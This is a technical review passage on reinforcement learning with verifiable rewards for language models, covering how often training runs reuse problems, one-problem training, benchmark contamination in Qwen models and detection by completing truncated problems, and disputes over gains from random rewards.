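Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it requires access to the models' weights or a fine-tuning service, and it measures performance after fine-tuning rather than as released. A user choosing a model for a specific, repetitive job may prefer that measure, but it doesn't show how a released model will handle unfamiliar problems.

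Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. If practice raises both scores, the model has probably learned something broader than the format of one test. The reworded MBPP exercises pass this check because they raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score by 11.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.4. The check is inconclusive for MuSR because Olmo 3 could barely do the only related benchmark in the experiment.

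## Experiments on reusing a small pool

Competition archives are finite and new problems with reliable answers take a long time to write, so a long training run reuses each problem many times. Too much repetition changes what a developer can learn from the training log and could make the model worse at new problems. Researchers have tested for the latter effect by shrinking the pool, in one case to a single problem.

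### How training runs return to problems

The simplest sampler makes one shuffled pass through the pool per epoch. Every problem then appears equally often, and a problem repeats after a short gap only if it falls near the end of one epoch and near the start of the next.

*DAPO*'s filter discards every group of rollouts with equal rewards, so it changes which of these problems the model learns from. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) report that such groups made up as much as 90% of a batch when they trained ether0, a model that answers questions about molecules. At that rate, a run with *DAPO*'s filter must draw about ten times as many problems per update, so it starts repeating the pool after about a tenth as many updates.

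Other samplers bring useful problems back sooner, to avoid rollouts from which the model learns nothing. ether0's sampler keeps a buffer of problems on which the model recently had mixed results. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) adds a waiting period and a limit on reuse. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) ranks problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's recent success rate on the problem. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a bug-fixing model on a pool of problems that grew during the run.

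| Sampler | Earliest return | Problems that return most |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pass | Next epoch | None |
| Shuffled pass with *DAPO*'s filter | Next epoch | None, but only problems with mixed results update the model |
| ether0, Narayanan and colleagues | Next step | Those that keep giving mixed results |
| Prompt Replay, Baroian and Berger | After a wait of ten steps | Those solved about half the time, up to 15 reuses each |
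| Priority ranking, Fatemi | Next step | Those solved about half the time |
| Kimi-Dev, Yang and colleagues | Early, because the pool starts small | The 1,200 problems in the starting pool |

In ether0's training, a quarter to a half of each batch came from the buffer, and a problem left the buffer once all its rollouts got the same reward. Several of the runs used groups of four. If the model solves a problem half the time and doesn't improve, all four rollouts are correct or all four are wrong 12.5% of the time, so the problem comes back eight times on average before it leaves. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time comes back 1.5 times on average. Late in training on one task, more than 40% of groups had mixed rewards with the buffer, compared with about 20% without it, and accuracy on held-out problems rose faster.

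A language model had reworded 75% of the problems in the final phase of ether0's training, sometimes adding irrelevant details. A problem could therefore reappear in different words, and a count of identical prompts would miss the repeat.

Prompt Replay stores only the question and generates new rollouts each time, so the model never trains on its old answers. In the main experiments, up to 24 of the 32 problems in each batch came from the buffer. A favoured problem could come up 16 times within 166 steps. If the buffer supplied its full share throughout, the run would have drawn only about 1,300 other problems from the pool of 13,000 in those 166 steps.

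Fatemi's sampler can also leave most of the pool unused. It gives every unseen problem a priority of 0.2, but a problem with three to five correct rollouts out of eight scores at least 0.23, so it is repeated before the remaining unseen problems are sampled. In a test with 1,000 problems and 250 steps of four problems each, uniform sampling covered the whole pool once, while the priority sampler covered only part of it. The priority sampler still scored higher on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 for almost the whole run. To limit forgetting, it retested one solved and three unsolved problems every ten steps and drew one batch in eight at random.

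Kimi-Dev's pool started with 1,200 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 tries, and Yang and colleagues added 500 harder ones every 100 steps. They used 1,024 problems per iteration and 20 iterations per 100 steps. If the sampler drew evenly from the current pool, each starting problem came up about 17 times before the first harder problems were added. Late in training, Yang and colleagues also put recent successful rollouts back into the batch, so the model trained again on its own answers. This is closer to imitation than ordinary RLVR is, and it could strengthen the model's memory of a particular solution.

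### Fewer problems, same number of draws

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of reuse. They fixed the total number of draws and varied the reuse factor, so runs with more repetition had fewer distinct problems. Each run used its own random subset of a pool of more than 50,000 mathematics problems, with the same mix of difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and measured accuracy on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

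Scores showed no clear loss up to a reuse factor of 25. At 100, the model overfitted, doing worse on the held-out problems than models trained with less repetition. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in both base and instruction-tuned models. They conclude that the total amount of training matters more than the number of distinct problems, as long as reuse is moderate.

Tan and colleagues could have missed a true loss of one or two points at a factor of 25. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the standard deviation between repeated runs was about 1.5 points. They ran each configuration three times, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

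The order of problems also differs between the runs. Tan and colleagues sorted each subset from easy to hard and repeated that order in every epoch, so the model goes from easy to hard once without reuse and 25 times with a reuse factor of 25. If returning to easy problems after hard ones helps, it could hide some of the harm from repetition.

At the highest factor, the sorting may have stopped mattering. With a budget of 50,000 draws, about the size of the full pool, a factor of 100 leaves 500 problems, fewer than one batch of 512, so the model would train on nearly the same batch at every step. A factor of 25 leaves 2,000 problems, or about four batches. The damage at 100 might therefore depend on how soon problems return as well as how often, and it might come later with smaller batches.

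The held-out problems come from the same source as the training problems, so some may have near-duplicates in the training data. Tan and colleagues describe the source dataset as deduplicated, but they don't report a separate search for near-duplicates of the 500 test problems. Any that remain would raise the scores of all the runs, but not necessarily by the same amount. For a reuse factor of 25, the full pool would contain about 25 times as many near-duplicates as the subset, but the run on the subset would train on each of its near-duplicates 25 times. If training on a near-duplicate once is enough to learn from it, the score of the run without repeats rises more, and reuse looks worse than it is. If learning takes many repetitions, the bias could go either way.

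### Training on one problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts per copy, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. For comparison, they trained the same model on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one.

| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
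| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on one problem worked as well as training on the full pool of 1,209. To find good candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on the whole pool and ranked the problems by how much its accuracy on each varied between epochs. The ranking mattered little, since almost every problem they tried, including some ranked low, raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward.

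Both runs, however, repeated their problems far more than Tan and colleagues' most extreme run did. At 128 problems per step, 2,000 steps on the pool of 1,209 problems come to about 212 epochs. The larger pool stopped producing clear gains after about 1,000 steps, or 106 epochs, close to the reuse factor at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting. The result shows that one heavily repeated problem can match 1,209 heavily repeated problems, but not how either would compare with 256,000 different problems, enough to fill 2,000 steps without repeats.

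#### Learning after the problem is solved

The model's accuracy on the single training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its benchmark scores kept rising. The average across six benchmarks rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when the model trained on one problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on another. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

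GRPO can still change the model at this stage because accuracy is rarely exactly 100%. If the model gets the problem right 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong rollout, which is about five of the 128 groups in each step. GRPO gives a lone failure in a group a large negative advantage, so these few failures have a strong effect. Wang and colleagues also added an entropy term, which rewards the model for varied word choices and affects training even when every answer is right.

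After about 1,400 steps on one problem and 1,800 on the other, the model's answers to its training problem turned into long, unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. By then it had attempted that problem more than a million times. Its answers to test problems were still readable and accurate.

#### A slightly wrong answer

One of the single problems offers unusually direct evidence that RLVR can teach a model the answer to a particular question. The problem is to find a wind speed, which is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The dataset's reference answer is 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6%. Since the reward required a match with the reference answer, accuracy close to 100% means the model had switched to 12.8.

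Getting better at mathematics would have moved the model towards 12.7, so it must have learned something specific to this question. It already gave the wrong answer, 12.8, occasionally. About 64 of the 1,024 rollouts in the first step would have ended in 12.8, enough for the update to strengthen that answer. This experiment resembles the one with planted wrong answers proposed in connection with Chen and colleagues' results, but it involved thousands of visits per problem, whereas Chen and colleagues' models had five. A leaked test problem in an ordinary pool gets far fewer visits, so the example shows that such learning is possible but not how fast it happens.

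### Why Qwen on MATH-500 is a weak test

The headline result depends on a starting score of 36.0%, which probably understates what the model could already do, because a correct answer in the wrong format gets no credit on the test. Wang and colleagues found that much of the improvement from training on some single problems, and from training on the full set, may come from fixing the format of the model's answers. Training on nearly any problem would teach the model the right format.

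Wang and colleagues also trained the model using only the entropy term, with no reward for correct answers. Its MATH-500 score rose by 27.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 37.6-point gain from training on one problem. A method that never checks answers can't teach the model which solutions are right, so most of the gain must be possible without learning any mathematics from the training problem.

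Baroian and Berger tested different waiting periods before reusing a problem on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and found that even a wait of two steps did no harm. They then trained the model on the same 32 problems at every step, and its average score on six benchmarks matched or beat that of a model trained on 13,000 problems. They declared the tests on this model invalid, citing earlier experiments in which Qwen2.5 models improved even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. Separate evidence suggests that Qwen2.5 models had memorised parts of MATH-500, so training could bring out remembered answers.

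#### Other models and newer tests

Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains from training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem, which helps rule out an explanation based only on Qwen's training data. But the entropy term alone also improved the Llama model, so the gains could still come from changes in format and answering habits.

Scores outside mathematics are harder to attribute to memorised benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of science questions, the Qwen model scored 30.2% before training and 32.2% or 33.4% after training on one mathematics problem, depending on the problem. The model trained on 1,209 problems scored 29.9%. These differences are small, but they show no sign that extreme repetition damaged the model's other abilities.

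Baroian and Berger's main experiments are a better guide to heavy but realistic reuse, because they used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, which small checks had found didn't improve with random rewards. Prompt Replay raised scores faster at first, then levelled off. In two of the three comparisons, the ordinary sampler eventually levelled off about two points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused problems too often or too soon. But they ran each setting only once, and scores are expected to differ by up to two points between runs, so it is uncertain whether Prompt Replay really lowers the final score.

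To rule out memorisation, a model should be tested on problems newer than it is. In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, released in 2024, on 1,005 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on the 2025 and 2026 AIME papers. Training with GRPO on this fixed pool raised its score from 5.6% to 11.5%. So the model learned something that helped on new problems, even if part of it was only how to finish and format an answer.

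Bao and colleagues then compared old problems with newly generated ones. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, wrote variants that changed a problem's structure but required the same skill.

| Training problems | Score on AIME 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1,005 real problems | 11.5% |
| The same, plus about 5,000 ordinary synthetic problems | about 12% |
| 6,000 more varied synthetic problems, made in advance | 14.5% |
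| The same number, made in 20 rounds to suit the current model | 16.5% |

In the last method, each round's problems were based on ones the model had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the model practiced the same skills without repeating the same answers. The two AIME papers contain 60 problems, so the rise from 14.5% to 16.5% is about one more problem solved per attempt at the test, compared with about three and a half more after training on 1,005 real problems. These results support training on a fixed pool of a thousand problems, but they don't show that a single problem would have worked as well on the new papers.

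### Repetition in other kinds of training

In supervised fine-tuning, repeating examples can work better than adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions, keeping the number of updates fixed. With 51,200 updates, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 17.2% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples, 38.8% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, and 38.4% after 128 passes over 400.

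Benchmark scores rose even though the model showed two usual signs of overfitting. After 32 epochs, it predicted every token of its training examples correctly, and its loss on held-out worked solutions had risen. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate to suit the single-pass run, so the setup didn't favour repetition.

Much of the difference came from whether the models finished their answers. Olmo models trained for one epoch completed only 24% of their answers before reaching the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% for those trained for 32 epochs. The single-epoch models therefore couldn't score above 24%. In a smaller experiment, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The model seems to have been learning to finish long solutions, and a few hundred examples were enough for that.

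Reuse has a limit here too, and that limit varies by model. At the same number of updates, Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

The spacing between repetitions may help explain when repetition becomes harmful. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, pre-trained a small model on mathematics text, adding different amounts of web text to vary the gap before the same mathematics was repeated. The MATH-500 score peaked after about 30 epochs with the shortest of three gaps and about 175 with the longest. The added web text also made the data more varied, so spacing may not account for the whole difference. But the result suggests a reason for a waiting period like Prompt Replay's, which is that a model learns more from a problem it has partly forgotten.

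Older research on games was less encouraging. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of levels of a platform game and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and poorly on the new ones. These agents had only the training levels to learn from, whereas a language model has already seen a great deal of mathematics before RLVR begins. If RLVR mainly improves how the model uses that knowledge, a few problems may be enough, even though a few levels were not enough for agents learning from scratch.

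### Sound tests, useless rewards and repeated leaks

A test can remain valid no matter how often a run repeats its training problems, as long as the pool contains none of the test problems or their near-duplicates. A model that has overfitted will score lower on such a test, as Tan and colleagues' models did at a reuse factor of 100, but the score is still a fair estimate of how well the model solves new problems.

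In the one-problem runs, training reward reflected neither the level of benchmark performance nor its improvement. The reward was near 100% while the model averaged at most about 36% on the six benchmarks, and it stayed flat for more than a thousand steps while that average rose.

Reuse also leaves few first visits, which are the only fair measure in the log of how well the current model does on new problems. A run of 10,000 draws with a reuse factor of 25 has only 400 first visits, all in the first 4% of the run. Samplers that mix old and new problems keep some first visits available later. In Prompt Replay, at least a quarter of each batch comes from the ordinary sampler, so a developer could log those problems separately and average their rewards during the first epoch.

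If test problems have leaked into the pool, the effect of reuse depends on whether the developer shrinks the pool or trains longer on it. Suppose a pool of 10,000 problems contains 50 from a 500-problem test.

| Run | Leaked problems seen | Visits to each | Visits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the full pool | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 25 passes over a random 400 | 2 on average | 25 | 50 on average |
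| 25 passes over the full pool | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |

Suppose, for illustration, that 25 visits raise accuracy on a leaked problem from 60% to 95%. The run on 400 problems then inflates the test score by 2/500 × 35, or 0.14 points, while training for 25 epochs on the full pool inflates it by 3.5 points. Shrinking the pool at a fixed number of draws means that fewer leaked test problems are each visited more often. Each extra epoch on a fixed pool revisits every leaked problem in it.

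Replay buffers make contamination worse because they repeat some leaked problems more than others. They favour problems the model solves only some of the time, so a test problem whose answer it has partly memorised is chosen over one it always or never solves. With Prompt Replay's settings, such a problem could come up 16 times before most of the pool had come up once. These are also the leaked problems on which further practice is most likely to make the model's answers reliable.

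A developer can look for this by counting how often each problem is drawn and checking the most frequently repeated ones against the test. Small pools are also easier to search in full. With a 500-problem test, a pool of 400 training problems gives 200,000 pairs to compare, while a pool of 10,000 gives five million. A language-model judge can read all 200,000 pairs without a first filter.

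## Signs of memorised benchmarks in released models

When a model's training data is private, outsiders can still prompt the model and look for responses that would be very unlikely unless it had trained on the test. This works best for memorised text, which usually comes from pre-training. Test problems that leak into the reinforcement-learning stage leave weaker evidence and need different detection methods.

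### Completing a cut-off problem

Wu and colleagues looked for memorised problems in four steps:

1. Cut each test problem off after the first 60% of its text.
2. Have the model continue the text, always choosing the most probable next token.
3. Check whether the continuation matches the missing 40% exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct answer.

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. When shown only the first 40% of the problem, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a question about divisors instead.

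| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly | Llama 3.1 8B completed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 contest problems) | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than both models. Qwen can complete problems from the older tests but not from these two, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on the older ones.

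The AIME results need some care because each year's set has only 30 problems. With 80% of the text visible, Qwen completed 17 problems from 2024 and five from 2025, while Llama completed four and three. A few matches at 80% are weak evidence of memorisation, since many AIME problems end in stock phrases that a model can guess. Qwen's answers are stronger evidence, because it solved four of the 2024 problems with the full text and four with only 40% of it, but five of the 2025 problems with the full text and none with 40%. Comparing only its full-text scores would not have revealed a leak, because it scored higher on the newer test.

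#### From memorised text to an inflated score

A model that can complete a cut-off problem has memorised the question but not necessarily the answer, because it can solve the problem in the usual way once it has generated the missing text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the full problems. It exactly completed 54.6% of the cut-off problems, and solving those at the same rate would give correct answers to about 39% of the full set, but it answered 53.6% correctly. It may also have memorised some answers, but the problems it memorised could be easier than average, and some inexact completions may have kept the original meaning.

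The test therefore can't measure how much memorisation raised the score. If the completed problems were the only ones leaked, the bound used earlier would put the model's accuracy on clean problems between 39% and 72%.

#### Why a clean result proves little

The same model can appear much less contaminated with a different prompt. When Wu and colleagues put the cut-off problems in Qwen's official chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation, the share the model answered correctly fell from 53.6% to 20.2%.

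Later training also makes memorisation harder to detect. Qwen3-14B-Base, the version before instruction training, completed 43.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems exactly, while the finished Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. Someone testing only the finished model would have seen little sign of a problem, though it still answered 24.8% of the cut-off problems correctly. Among the Qwen3 base models, the completion rate rises from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion, so a small model may appear uncontaminated because it has memorised less.

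*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to more models. With 80% of each MATH-500 problem visible, three Qwen models gave the correct answer 58–60% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a Llama model. On AIME 2025, all four scored between 0% and 3.3%. Part of the Qwen models' drop is due to difficulty, because these models solve few AIME 2025 problems even with the full text. Exact completion of the problem text is a better measure here, because a problem's difficulty doesn't make its text harder to recite.

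Tu and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to check whether Qwen models are better at completing questions of any kind. The Llama model completed 19.9% of them exactly, and the three Qwen models completed between 12.5% and 23.1%, so Qwen has no general advantage. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics problems, which follow templates, may still be easier to complete than factual questions. They describe the test as precise but not exhaustive, since it can miss a leak if the model trained on a reworded copy.

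### Gains from random rewards

Whether Qwen memorised MATH-500 matters for a dispute about what RLVR teaches. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems, changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 points |
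| it matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| it matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| a coin came up heads | 21.4 points |
| it contained a boxed result, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they carry no information about mathematics. For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were nearly right, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

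Training with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers barely improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues concluded that Qwen had learned useful habits in pre-training and that RLVR brought them out.

#### Writing code that never runs

"Spurious Rewards" looks most closely at a habit it calls code reasoning. Before RLVR, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 included Python code, although the model could not run the code and made up its output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

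If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%. That ten-point gain is about half of the 21.4 points. The estimate is rough because it assumes that code helps equally on the problems where the model had not been using it.

Shao and colleagues also encouraged code reasoning directly by starting every answer with a sentence that promised to use Python. This raised the model's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they then withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding boxed results no longer produced a gain, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code reasoning is therefore part of the explanation, but other habits, such as repeating text less often, probably contribute.

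Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of using code may have come from data similar to the benchmark. The model kept using code when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped when they retold the problems as different stories. A model trained on many code solutions to MATH-style problems could behave this way without having memorised any answers.

#### A low starting score

Much of the gain from training with random rewards may have come only from undoing the effect of an unhelpful prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards raised the score of Shao and colleagues' model from 49.4% to about 71%, roughly what the untrained model can score without the template. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, about six points above the untrained model's 72.2%.

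In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe an even simpler way to get most of the gain, a prompt that raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default. According to their paper, irrelevant placeholder text can be enough to raise the score.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. Tu and colleagues found similar problems with scores after training. One small model, Open-RS3-1.5B, was reported to score 46.7% on AIME 2024 but scored 30.9% in their standardised evaluation, which averaged 32 attempts.

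None of this shows that the 72.2% is free of contamination. A better prompt may help the model reason or help it recall solutions it has seen, so why random rewards produce a gain and how much the model has memorised are partly separate questions.

### A test on fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains to memorisation. They considered the alternative that Qwen is strong enough at mathematics to improve under almost any reward. If so, they argued, random rewards should also help on problems that could not have been in its training data.

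To test this, they wrote a program that generates RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 operations. The expressions use integers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. In separate runs for five-operation and ten-operation expressions, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and held back another 300.

Correct rewards steadily improved the model, which eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the model learning the answer format. Performance collapsed when they inverted the reward.

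The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen at everything, but it can't show that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, because both the training and test problems changed from competition mathematics to arithmetic. Long arithmetic needs accurate calculation, so a habit that helps Qwen set up solutions to competition problems might not improve its arithmetic, even if it had never seen MATH-500.

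The reward was different as well. The answers often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never match them exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

One example problem is 45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², which equals about 8586.0004. A model that ignored the middle term and added the two squares would answer 8586 and earn a reward of 0.9998. An answer of 8,600 would earn about 0.5. Correct rewards therefore gave the model far more detailed feedback than they do on MATH, where an answer earns 1 or 0. This makes the contrast between correct and random rewards look larger than it would with a 1-or-0 reward. The more detailed feedback doesn't explain why random rewards failed,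 since a coin flip is equally uninformative on either task.

Newly written competition problems, with the usual prompt and a reward of 1 or 0, would make a better control. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues' results on AIME. On AIME 2024, which Qwen had partly memorised, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This supports memorisation as the explanation, but 4.5 points on a 30-problem test is little more than one problem. A model also has less chance to benefit from good habits if most of the problems are too hard for it.

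Wu and colleagues' other evidence has a similar weakness. They compared the model's answers before and after training with random rewards, using a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on arithmetic problems of both lengths. They see the higher figure as a sign of recall. But the overlap on MATH-500 was 0.56 after training with correct rewards, so most of the difference comes from the task. Competition solutions may have more standard wording.

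### How a coin flip can change a model

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they are as likely to go to a good answer as to a bad one. Shao and colleagues suggested that the clipping rule upsets this balance.

Once a token's probability has risen or fallen to the clipping limit, usually 20% above or below its old value, the algorithm ignores updates that would move it further away but still applies updates that would move it back.

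Wu and colleagues show why this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit can take effect, and it pushes the probability up. Over many steps, random rewards could make the model's most likely behaviour even more likely.

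This mechanism would strengthen a memorised answer and a habit of writing code in the same way, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues use it to argue that training strengthens remembered answers, since the number tokens in Qwen's MATH-500 answers already had high probabilities before training. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* uses it to explain the spread of code reasoning. The original 2025 version left the exact mechanism to future work.

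Shao and colleagues tested the idea by turning clipping off in three ways. The reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance.

#### A reply that finds gains without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with random rewards when clipping was off, and could get worse when it was on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

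That calculation is less decisive than it looks because it compares typical sizes, and under random rewards the larger part points up as often as down. Averaging over the 2,048 rollouts in one of their training steps would shrink independent random pushes by a factor of about 45. It would not shrink a consistent bias, so a correction 17 times smaller could still matter. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

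Chen, Li and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more. Averaged over six runs each, random rewards had these effects on MATH-500:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66% | 74% |

Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gains, because a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved and a possibly contaminated small Qwen model did not. The Qwen result does suggest that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. But the Llama is a poor example of a clean model, because they report that both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500.

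Its starting score is also suspicious. *DeepSeek-R1* reported 89.1% on MATH-500 for the same model, with a higher limit on answer length than the 8,192 tokens Chen, Li and colleagues allowed. Some of the gain in their experiment could therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit. The 7B Qwen started at 64% in their experiment, compared with 49.4% in Shao and colleagues', and gained only six points. That fits the idea that random rewards help most when the prompt has held the model back.

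Their theory explains why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. With correct rewards, the total push towards the correct answers, in their units, is 12 × 4/16 = 3. Coin-flip rewards reduce that push by an average of 3, so the average push is zero, as it is for any number of correct rollouts. The reduction varies less as more rollouts are correct, which makes training steadier, but something else must cause the improvement.

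#### Strength without contamination

*Mirage or Method?* also puts less weight on contamination, concluding that a model's existing strength at a task better predicts the unusual results. It sorts model-task pairs by whether the test had leaked and whether the model was already good at the task. Qwen2.5 on mathematics counts as both strong and possibly contaminated. Two subsets of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, count as clean tasks on which both Qwen and Llama are strong.

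The clean tasks make this comparison more useful than one between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500. But the paper has no example of a model that is weak at a task despite contamination, so it can't fully separate the two causes. The small Qwen model in Chen, Li and colleagues' work is close to such an example, and it didn't improve.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the model for layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This definition assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain, because a question the model had learned to solve would also meet it.

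Models with public training data offer another check. *Olmo 3* reports training its base model with random rewards after removing test problems from the data. The model's benchmark scores did not rise, which suggests that the evaluation was not rewarding recall. This doesn't show that memorisation explains Qwen's gains, because Olmo may also lack Qwen's habits. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of an open model on the same code solutions, include MATH-500 in the data for only one, and then train both with random rewards.

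In their October 2026 survey, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi call the mechanism an open question because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the answer matters for nearly all of them. Whichever explanation is right, gains on MATH-500 from Qwen2.5-Math are weak evidence for a new training method. A developer can at least run the same training with random rewards and report how much better the new method does.

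### Tests written after a model's release

Comparing a model's scores on an old test and on one written after the model's release can reveal contamination only if the two tests are equally hard.

Wu and colleagues' AIME results show why it is hard to attribute a drop in scores on newer problems to memorisation alone. Averaged over 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. Memorisation may explain some of the drop, given the model's ability to complete the 2024 problems. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, even though its base model couldn't complete any of the 2024 problems from 60% of the text. The 2025 problems may have been harder for models of this kind.

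Chance also affects score differences. For a model that solves half the problems, the difference between its scores on two 30-problem tests has a standard error of about 13 points with one attempt per problem. If its success rates on individual problems are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the standard error stays above seven points no matter how many attempts the model makes.

GSM1k, from 2024, was an early attempt to properly match a new test set's difficulty to that of an existing benchmark. Researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned about 1,200 new grade-school maths problems to match GSM8K on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new set, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text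 tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate, which points to memorisation as only part of the cause.

MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after they take place, has used human results to adjust for difficulty. If people find one year's AIME harder than another's, a model should score lower on it too. In 2025 its researchers found that most models did about 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than human results would predict. This gap is better evidence of contamination than a raw drop in scores between years, though problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for models.

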